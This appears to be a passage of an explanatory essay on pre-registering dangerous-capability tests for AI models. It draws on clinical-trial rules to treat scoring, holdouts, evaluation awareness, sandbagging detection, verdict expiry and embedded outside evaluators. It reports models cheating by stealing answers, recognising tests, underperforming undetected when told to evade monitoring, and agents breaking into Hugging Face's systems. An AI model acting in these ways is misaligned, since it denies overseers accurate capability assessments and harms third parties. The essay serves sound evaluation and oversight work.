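| Successes | 27 of 60 (45%) | 33% to 58% | Inconclusive |

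A developer that could choose the rule afterwards would choose the first row. That row is also METR's standard rule, and it is reasonable for a general test of software skill, since a model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. In a hacking test, however, the tester may be looking for the ability to break into the machine that holds the answers. The plan could therefore count a cheat as a success if it required the ability being tested. Otherwise, the tester would close the loophole and run the task again.

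METR believes that the prompts in the scaffold and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. If the level 1 prompts discouraged cheating and the level 0 prompts didn't, some of the apparent gain or loss between the levels would come from the scoring rule, so the tester should keep the instructions about permitted methods the same at every level.

Fixing a rule in advance stops anyone from picking the most convenient one later, but the rule may still be a bad one. METR could have followed its standard rule and reported only 11.3 hours, but it published all three figures to show readers how uncertain the result was. A plan could require the tester to calculate the score under each of the three treatments and to report "below" only if all three lead to that verdict.

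## What if a better method appears midway, or the model holds back?

The worked plan fixes three levels of elicitation, but testers often find the best method only by reading transcripts of failures. A tester who sees a model repeatedly search the same machines might write a tool that keeps a map of the network. She couldn't have listed the tool beforehand, because the failure gave her the idea. If a plan has to name every change in advance, it seems to rule out much of what good testers do.

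### Changes nobody planned

Interim results can also make sponsors want to change a trial. Suppose an interim analysis shows that patients in one arm often don't take their drug, and the sponsor wants to drop that arm although the protocol doesn't provide for it. The FDA strongly discourages such a change unless the sponsor has discussed it with the agency first. The sponsor might have made some other change if the results had been different, and nobody can calculate the trial's error rate without a written rule for those choices. The conditional error principle can sometimes keep the error rate under control after an unplanned change.

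The same policy in a capability test would rule out the map of the network. But the FDA guards against changes that help the sponsor's claim, and the map can only hurt a claim that the model is below the threshold, provided the model must also score below it with the old set-up. The plan can therefore let the tester add any method at any time and restrict only what she removes. In the worked example, the model solved 26 of 60 tasks at level 2, which was inconclusive. If she then dropped seven of the solved tasks as too easy, the score would become 19 of 53 and the verdict would change to "below".

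The FDA is more lenient about changes prompted by outside news, such as a side effect found in a different study. If the sponsor acts on that news alone, the analysis stays valid, and the agency will often accept the change. But the FDA considers it hard to verify that nothing else influenced the decision if the sponsor has seen its interim results, because the sponsor could then act on the news only when that suits it.

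A capability tester can't meet that condition, because she has to study the results to improve the set-up. In her case, the more likely abuse is ignoring new methods from outside. New scaffolds appear often, and a developer that is happy with a low score has no reason to try them. A plan could address this by setting a cutoff date and a minimum gain. For example, it might require the tester to try every published method that raised scores on a similar test by at least 10 points and came out before she opened the last sealed block, regardless of her own model's score.

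### Trials that let new treatments in

Some trials can add treatments that nobody had chosen when the trial began. In a platform trial, a master protocol sets the terms on which any new treatment joins, including which patients may receive it, what it has to outperform and when it must be dropped. PREVAIL II, the Ebola trial described earlier, began by comparing ZMapp plus standard care with standard care alone, based on deaths within 28 days. The FDA notes that investigators could add other drugs as new arms. If a drug proved effective, they could also add it to the standard care or replace the standard care with it, and later drugs would then have to outperform the new standard.

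A drug added midway through a trial can look better than it is. Suppose care improves during the trial, so that 40 percent of control patients die in the first half and 30 percent in the second. If a useless drug joins halfway, 30 percent of the patients who take it will die. It will seem to save lives when compared with all the control patients, 35 percent of whom died. Investigators can avoid this error by comparing the drug only with control patients who enrolled during the same period.

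A master protocol is a better model for a capability test than a list of arms. The plan would fix the threshold, the source of the tasks, the scoring and the minimum effort for each method, and leave the methods open. The timing problem also arises if the tester writes more tasks later. Suppose her best set-up scored 43 percent on the original tasks, and a new scaffold scores 38 percent on newly written ones. The scaffold's lower score may only mean that the new tasks are harder, so she should run the old set-up on them too. If the old set-up scores only 30 percent, the scaffold is an improvement.

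A platform trial can go on enrolling patients for as long as people fall ill, but a tester can run out of tasks.

### Tasks run out and leak

A tester can validly measure a new scaffold on tasks that weren't used to develop it, just as a sponsor can use new patients for a second stage. In the worked plan, the tester opens her last sealed block at level 2. If she then reads the transcripts and thinks of the network map, she has no block left to test it on. At 60 fresh tasks per method, ten methods would need 600 tasks, more than twice the number in METR's suite.

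Tasks also lose their value when solutions become public, because a model may have seen them in training. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write attacks for known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen the material before, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The fresh tasks supported the first result, but 20 tasks give a rough measurement. A model that solved ten would have a 95 percent interval of 30 to 70 percent for its success rate.

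Leaked tasks raise scores, so in a dangerous capability test they tend to cause false alarms rather than false reassurance. But a model that has seen a task before may recognise it as part of a test and hold back.

### Using the same held-out tasks again

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, found a way to reuse held-out data, which they call a reusable holdout. The analyst may do whatever she likes with her development data, but only a program can access the held-out data. It works as follows:

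1. The analyst sends the program something to check, for instance a scaffold that solved 45 percent of the development tasks.
2. The program calculates the score on the held-out data and compares the two.
3. If they are close, it returns only a confirmation.
4. If they are far apart, the analyst has fitted her method too closely to the development data. The program returns a score blurred with random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget is used up, it stops answering.

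This works because she can tailor a method to the held-out data only if she learns something about them, and she learns very little from a confirmation. The number of checks the program can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of mismatches grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) presents this cap on mismatches as a weakness and proposes an alternative that can check more kinds of claims.

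The method suits large datasets better than capability tests. It assumes that the held-out items are independent draws from one source, and ten versions of the same puzzle are not independent. The noise also has to be large enough to hide the effect of any single item. In a block of 60 tasks, one task moves the score by 1.7 points, and noise several times that size would hide a gain of five points. Finally, the method protects only what the program returns, and a tester who reads the transcripts of the held-out runs learns far more.

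Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler approach that suits a capability test with levels. It depends on counting the combinations of answers the analyst could have received. Five yes-or-no answers have 32 possible combinations, so the risk of a false result on the next check could be as much as 32 times higher. But suppose the program tells the tester only whether the model has reached the "above" line, and the test ends if it has. While the test continues, every answer so far has been "no", so only one combination is possible. The answers can't have steered her towards methods that suit the held-out tasks, and the risk of wrongly clearing the model doesn't grow.

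She could then use all 180 sealed tasks at every level instead of 60. She would report "below" at level 2 if the model solved 76 or fewer. A model that can solve half of such tasks would score that low about 2 percent of the time. A model that can solve 40 percent would get the verdict "below" about 75 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent under the original plan.

In exchange, she can't read any of the sealed transcripts, so she has only the 60 development tasks to learn from and fine-tune on. Someone else would have to check the sealed runs for refusals and software faults. This approach is therefore best for a tester with few tasks and a set-up that already works reliably.

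### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a tumour in a clinical trial, a language model may perform differently because it is being tested. *Declare and Justify* names deliberate underperformance and methods unknown to the testers as reasons why elicitation may fall short. To underperform only on tests, a model would have to tell them from real use.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They measured the chance that a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 50 percent. The models scored between 76 and 89 percent, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. Li and colleagues built on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which the best results were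 83 percent overall and 95 percent for transcripts of models working as agents.

These figures probably overstate what models notice without being asked, because Li and colleagues asked them directly and used the wording that worked best for each model on a sample of the transcripts. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly.

Another measure is how often a model mentions, unprompted, that it may be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that this rate rose from 20 to 80 percent during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The commentator thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.8* that Anthropic found more such remarks from that model than from its recent predecessors, although one of Anthropic's tools indicated the opposite. These counts are a lower limit on how often models notice tests, because a model may notice a test and not mention it.

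A model that recognises a test won't necessarily do worse on it. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its safety-related behaviour changed. This shows that recognising a test can affect behaviour, but not that models hide abilities. More direct evidence comes from tests in which researchers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring. It could sometimes underperform on purpose without detection, according to the news site Sify. OpenAI says Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions, but in Astra's system card, which reports its safety tests, the company lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results.

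Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that current models sometimes reason about holding back during training when they have enough information about that training. They did so more often when they picked up the information from their surroundings than when the researchers supplied it. Overall, the evidence suggests that some models could hold back, but there is little sign that they do so on real capability tests without being told to, though such signs would be hard to spot.

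### Which signs should trigger fine-tuning?

A plan could list signs of underperformance and require further fine-tuning if any of them appears. The figures in this table are only illustrations.

| Sign | Possible trigger | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that it is in a test, or that it will do badly on purpose | One case in 1,000 transcripts | The model may not write it down |
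| It does worse when a task looks like a test | A gap of 10 points from the same tasks presented as ordinary work | The model may see through the disguise |
| It does worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless ones of similar difficulty | A gap of 15 points | It may know less about the dangerous subject |
| Reinforcement learning improves its score on harmless tasks but not on dangerous ones | No gain after the same amount of training | It may have too few successes to learn from |

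Anthropic has already run a check like the first one. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi quotes the company's description of it, in which a model graded 1,000 randomly sampled transcripts from dangerous capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. If a model openly planned to fail in 0.3 percent of its runs, a sample that size would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. Anthropic thought it unlikely that a model would sandbag and never mention it. thezvi doubts that this will stay true, and OpenAI's findings about Astra support that doubt.

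The second sign depends on disguising the test convincingly. Li and colleagues included GDPval, a benchmark of realistic work tasks. GPT-5.4 tended to treat the tasks as real work, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro more often noticed signs of grading. A disguise that works on one model may fail on another, so the tester should check it each time by asking the model whether the transcripts look like tests.

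None of these signs is reliable enough to decide whether to fine-tune. In the main game run by Taylor and colleagues, the team looking for hidden abilities first worked without training the models and classified only one of the five correctly. It flagged all three honest models and missed one of the two that were underperforming. The other team had trained odd habits into honest models, such as using too many double negatives. In Jang and colleagues' experiments, an outside model that read only the final answers did much better, and reliably told underperforming models from weaker ones. The difference may be in how the models underperformed, since Taylor and colleagues found underperformance harder to detect in models that had learned to copy a weaker model's actual answers.

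A false alarm does little harm, since it only leads to some extra training. Signs that a model is holding back should therefore only add to the basic fine-tuning that every model gets. If one appears, the tester would have to train the model on correct examples of the dangerous task itself. Until she has, she could report "inconclusive" but not "below".

### How far does fine-tuning overcome underperformance?

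In experiments, fine-tuning on correct examples has worked well against deliberate underperformance. Reinforcement learning is less dependable because it has nothing to reward if a model never produces a good answer. Jang and colleagues trained models to avoid good answers, then tried to reverse this with reinforcement learning. It restored the ability of models that had been weakly trained this way, but the scores of strongly trained ones stayed low. Some models improved on the tasks they were not avoiding, which is why the last sign in the table is useful.

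When Jang and colleagues instead trained the same models on correct examples, the models regained their ability after about 10 to 100 training steps. The researchers call this a sense check, because a full set of correct examples may not exist for the abilities that matter most. Barnett and Thiergart make the same point about security flaws. Nobody can write an example of how to exploit a kind of flaw that no person has found, although a model might be able to exploit it.

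A more mundane obstacle arose in Taylor and colleagues' game. One of the underperforming models held back only on hacking exercises that required tools, and the team ran out of time to set up fine-tuning for that kind of task. The team therefore never trained the model on those exercises and classified it as honest. Later analysis showed that one correct demonstration would have raised the model's score by about 35 points. A developer should have fine-tuning ready for the kind of task in the test before the testing period begins.

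The size of a model's gain doesn't show how much ability it was holding back. The password that unlocked this model raised its score by only 13 points, so more than half of its 35-point gain came from something else, perhaps ordinary learning. Another model, which wasn't sandbagging, gained 10 points on a science test from a single demonstration. A tester shouldn't accuse a model of sandbagging just because it improved.

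Real sandbagging may also be harder to remove. Taylor and colleagues trained the behaviour into their models, and both underperforming models came from the same base model. They warn that a model with its own reasons for holding back might resist. They also caution that ten models across their two games are too few to estimate how often the method would fail.

### How long should "below the threshold" stand?

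A verdict of "below" combines two claims. The first, that the model got a certain score with the methods the testers tried, stays true as long as the model doesn't change. The second, that nobody can do much better, can go out of date as soon as someone finds a better method, as it would have when a new scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 5 to 71 percent.

Barnett and Thiergart depict the assurance from a test as a bar that fades as the developer scales up its models, so a new test has to begin before the assurance from the old one runs out. The same would apply to a model that stays the same while scaffolds improve. Suppose a model solves 16 of 60 tasks at level 2 of the worked plan. The upper end of its interval is 39 percent, 11 points below the 50 percent threshold. If the developer's records show that new methods typically added two points a month to its earlier models' scores,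 that margin would last about five months. If they sometimes added four points a month, it would last less than three, and the developer should plan for that case.

Nobody seems to have measured such a rate for a fixed model, so the first expiry dates would be guesses. A date also gives no protection against a jump like GPT-4 Turbo's. The plan should therefore list events that end the verdict early:

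- Someone publishes a method that raised a comparable model's score by more than the remaining room.
- The developer trains the model further, or gives its users a powerful new tool.
- An outsider gets the model to do something that the testers reported it couldn't do.

When a verdict expires but the model is unchanged, the results for the old methods still hold, so the tester needs to test only the new ones. The developer should keep a reserve of sealed tasks for these tests. If nobody runs them in time, the verdict would become "inconclusive", and the developer would have to treat the model as above the threshold.

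This works only while the developer controls access to the model. A developer can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, or withdraw the model. If it publishes the weights, or someone steals them, attackers can try new scaffolds and fine-tuning for years, and the developer can't withdraw the model after a later verdict of "above". Before publishing weights, a developer therefore needs a margin large enough to cover every improvement it expects over the model's useful life.

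## Who should see interim results and decide on changes?

In the worked plan, one tester improves the set-up, reads the transcripts, counts the successes and reports the verdict. If she works for the developer, her employer gains from a low score. Drug regulators discourage sponsors from running a confirmatory trial this way. Normally, only people with no role in running the trial see how the arms compare before it ends. A capability test can adopt some of this separation, but the people doing the elicitation can't work blind.

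### How a trial keeps its staff from seeing the results

An independent data monitoring committee sees interim results and recommends changes. The ICH wants the committee's members to come from outside the sponsor, with no conflict of interest and no other role in the trial. A separate group of statisticians, preferably also from outside the sponsor, analyses the data and writes reports for the committee. A charter sets out when the committee meets, what the reports contain, how members reach a recommendation and how they keep the results confidential.

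The committee sends its recommendation to a few designated people at the sponsor who don't work on the trial. It usually sends only the recommendation, such as continuing with the higher dose, without the results behind it. If it recommends stopping early, it may include the main results, because the sponsor has to decide whether to stop.

The FDA wants the committee to carry out the plan rather than search the results for new things to change. It advises the sponsor and the committee to discuss hypothetical results beforehand and check that everyone would find the planned response reasonable. A sponsor can also set up a second body just for the adaptations. This allows more specialists to take part and lets the monitoring committee concentrate on patients' safety, but the two bodies then have to agree on what they may tell each other.

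Keeping interim results secret makes unplanned changes easier to trust, and it also protects the way people run the trial. If the drug shows only a small benefit halfway through, perhaps by chance, doctors who hear this may stop recommending the trial and patients may drop out, which no statistical method can correct for.

In some trials, doctors and patients know who is receiving which treatment, for instance when one treatment is surgery. The ICH still strongly recommends that they not see the totals for each arm. A doctor may know that her own patient recovered on the new treatment without knowing how the other patients did.

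### What a new sample size gives away

A committee can reveal a result without stating it. Suppose that a trial of a blood pressure drug will enrol enough patients to have a 90 percent chance of success if the interim estimate is correct. If the standard deviation between patients is 10 mmHg, the formula is

n per arm = 2 × 10² × (1.96 + 1.28)² / d² ≈ 2,100 / d²

where d is the drug's advantage at the interim analysis. If the sponsor announces a new target of 233 patients per arm, anyone who knows the rule can calculate that d is √(2,100/233), or about 3 mmHg. A doctor who had hoped for 5 might lose interest.

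Sponsors can limit the leak by allowing only a few sample sizes. If the rule allows 150 patients per arm for an advantage of 4 mmHg or more and 250 for anything smaller, someone who learns the new size can infer only whether the estimated advantage was at least 4 mmHg. The sponsor can also tell hospitals only that recruitment is continuing. The ICH allows the sponsor to put the details of the rule in a confidential appendix to the charter instead of in the protocol.

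### When a sponsor may look

Regulators sometimes let a sponsor see interim results to make a decision such as choosing a dose, which affects the drug's whole development and which sponsors normally make themselves. The FDA might accept access for a small number of the sponsor's staff if they have no other part in running the trial and don't pass on what they learn. The ICH wants a compelling reason, stated at the planning stage, and a detailed record of who saw what. Regulators can then check whether the trial changed after someone at the sponsor saw the data.

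The ICH allows sponsors a larger role in exploratory trials, but still wants them to weigh the benefit of taking part in interim decisions against the risk to the trial's integrity. In a capability test, the developer's staff could likewise see everything during the work on development tasks, but as little as possible of the run on held-out tasks.

The FDA generally stays out of planned decisions. It reviews the plan beforehand and may ask for the minutes of the committee's open sessions during the trial. The minutes of closed sessions stay confidential until the trial ends, unless patients are in danger.

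### What a capability test can separate

The developer often builds the scaffold, runs the test, reads the transcripts and decides whether to continue. At OpenAI, the members of the Safety Advisory Group are company leaders, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This resembles a trial in which the sponsor's managers serve as the monitoring committee.

Keeping transcripts from the testers would remove the conflict of interest but ruin the test, because testers improve the set-up by reading failed attempts. However, other people can do some of the testers' jobs.

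| Job | In a confirmatory trial | In a capability test with separate roles |
|---|---|---|
| Improving what the study measures | Nobody, since the drug stays the same | The developer's elicitation team |
| Holding the unseen data | Independent statisticians | An outside custodian of the sealed tasks |
| Deciding on changes | The committee recommends and the sponsor decides | The plan decides, and an outside committee rules on exceptions |
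| Judging unclear outcomes | Assessors who don't know which treatment a patient received | Graders who don't know the running total |

The custodian would run the frozen set-up on each sealed block. But the model usually runs on the developer's computers, which can record every task they receive. The plan could list who may open those records and require a log of each access. Even so, it is safest to assume that the developer has seen a block once the model has attempted it.

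The elicitation team needs to learn from some of the transcripts in the sealed block, but if it gets all of them it can count the successes. The custodian could give it ten failed attempts chosen at random. A fault that causes a quarter of the failures would appear at least once in the sample 94 percent of the time, and the team would not learn the total. It would know only that the model hadn't reached the "above" line, because testing continued under the plan. A team that doesn't know whether the model is 5 or 25 points below the threshold has less reason to reduce its effort.

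The worked plan specifies when to go on to the next level, but people still have to decide whether the team put in the minimum effort, whether a failure was spurious, and whether a shortage of money justifies stopping. A committee whose members gain nothing from the model's release should make these decisions.

Scoring is probably the easiest job to separate, since a grader needs transcripts but no access to the model. Suppose the model has 22 successes at level 2 and one run is in dispute. The verdict is "below" if the grader calls that run a failure and "inconclusive" if she calls it a success. A grader who doesn't know the total can't be tempted to score the run to get a particular verdict.

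### What outside evaluators get

Outside testers already needed deeper access for GPT-4. Before OpenAI released the model in 2023, the team that later became METR tested early versions, but *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that the team would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to judge the model's risky abilities reliably. By 2025, OpenAI was giving outside testers early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for release, according to its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic that year, it also received internal documents, written answers and interviews with staff.

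Time has sometimes been a bigger constraint. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The three outside researchers who investigated initially had two days at OpenAI, later extended to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The researchers had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than people.

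In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The same month, both companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. That pledge seems weaker than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers it plausible that OpenAI's later arrangements satisfy the accord but argues that they fall short of what Altman promised.

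Anthropic began giving METR access in October. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares three of these five arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
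| Access | Tools and systems broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and records, and approved employees | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts of earlier runs |
| Publication | No prior approval, and limited redactions | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

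CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that redactions under the arrangement may cover customer data, legally privileged information and some details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. By contrast, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, does narrower reviews for Anthropic and needs the company's permission to publish.

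OpenAI keeps more control. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The article also quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

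In a drug trial, an outside committee has the data and controls how much the sponsor learns, whereas OpenAI has the data itself and controls how much its assessors learn. The assessors' main protection is that they can describe these limits in public. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which is a little like the ICH's record of who saw what. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise treats the right to explain the limits of an assessor's work as an essential part of the agreement.

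Financial conflicts of interest are a smaller problem than they might seem. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce takes none for its pilot, although developers supply the computing power. Goodfire's work looks less like an audit because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

These arrangements still don't separate the jobs in a capability test. OpenAI's first assessments are designed to check whether its models behave as intended and its safeguards work, not to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability. METR may design its own elicitation experiments on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but in describing METR's access, OpenAI mentions checkpoints (saved versions of the model), transcripts and monitoring records, not fine-tuning. At Anthropic, METR could presumably fine-tune models if the company's own risk teams can. An evaluator allowed to fine-tune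 could run level 2 of the worked plan itself, or check the developer's attempt by trying to beat it.

### Where to keep the plan

If only the developer has the plan, it can rewrite the plan after seeing the scores. Publishing it beforehand prevents this and lets anyone compare the plan with the report, but it also gives developers something to train against. Sealed tasks have to stay secret, and so do some of the triggers for extra fine-tuning. One trigger in the previous section was a model writing, in one of 1,000 transcripts, that it was in a test. A developer who knew this could train the model not to write such things, but the model might still hold back. Developers could also train on the plan by accident, because they use text from the web, and a published account of how testers disguise their tasks might help the next model recognize them.

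Most of the plan doesn't have this problem and can be public, including the threshold, the levels of elicitation, the cut-offs, the scoring rule and the minimum budget. To meet a published minimum of 80 hours of scaffolding work, for example, a developer has to do the work or falsify its records.

Sponsors of drug trials may similarly keep the exact adaptation rule from doctors and most of their own staff, but they file it with the regulator before the trial starts. The FDA also expects them to submit the committee's minutes, including those of closed sessions, when they apply for approval. An AI regulator with few technical staff could also hold the plan during the test and check afterwards whether the developer followed it.

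If no regulator holds the confidential part, someone else could. An embedded evaluator would understand it best, but the developer may control the evaluator's access. A government body such as the AI Security Institute is more independent of the developer, but it can't keep a model off the market as the FDA can with a drug. A committee of the developer's board, like the one that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, is not independent enough to be the only holder.

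A developer that trusts nobody with its plan can publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short string calculated from its contents. Changing one word of the plan changes the string, so readers can later check that the plan is the original. But the developer could publish hashes of five plans and reveal only the most convenient one. The rules would have to allow only one plan for each model and require the developer to reveal it by a fixed date.

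The outside holder also needs the right to publish its findings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit before it is fixed, but harder to justify for a finding that the developer skipped level 2, which wouldn't help attackers. Transluce's terms would be a serious obstacle here, because an unreleased model is internal-only. If Transluce found that OpenAI had broken its plan for such a model, it could tell the board's committee but couldn't publish the finding, even while employees were using the model.
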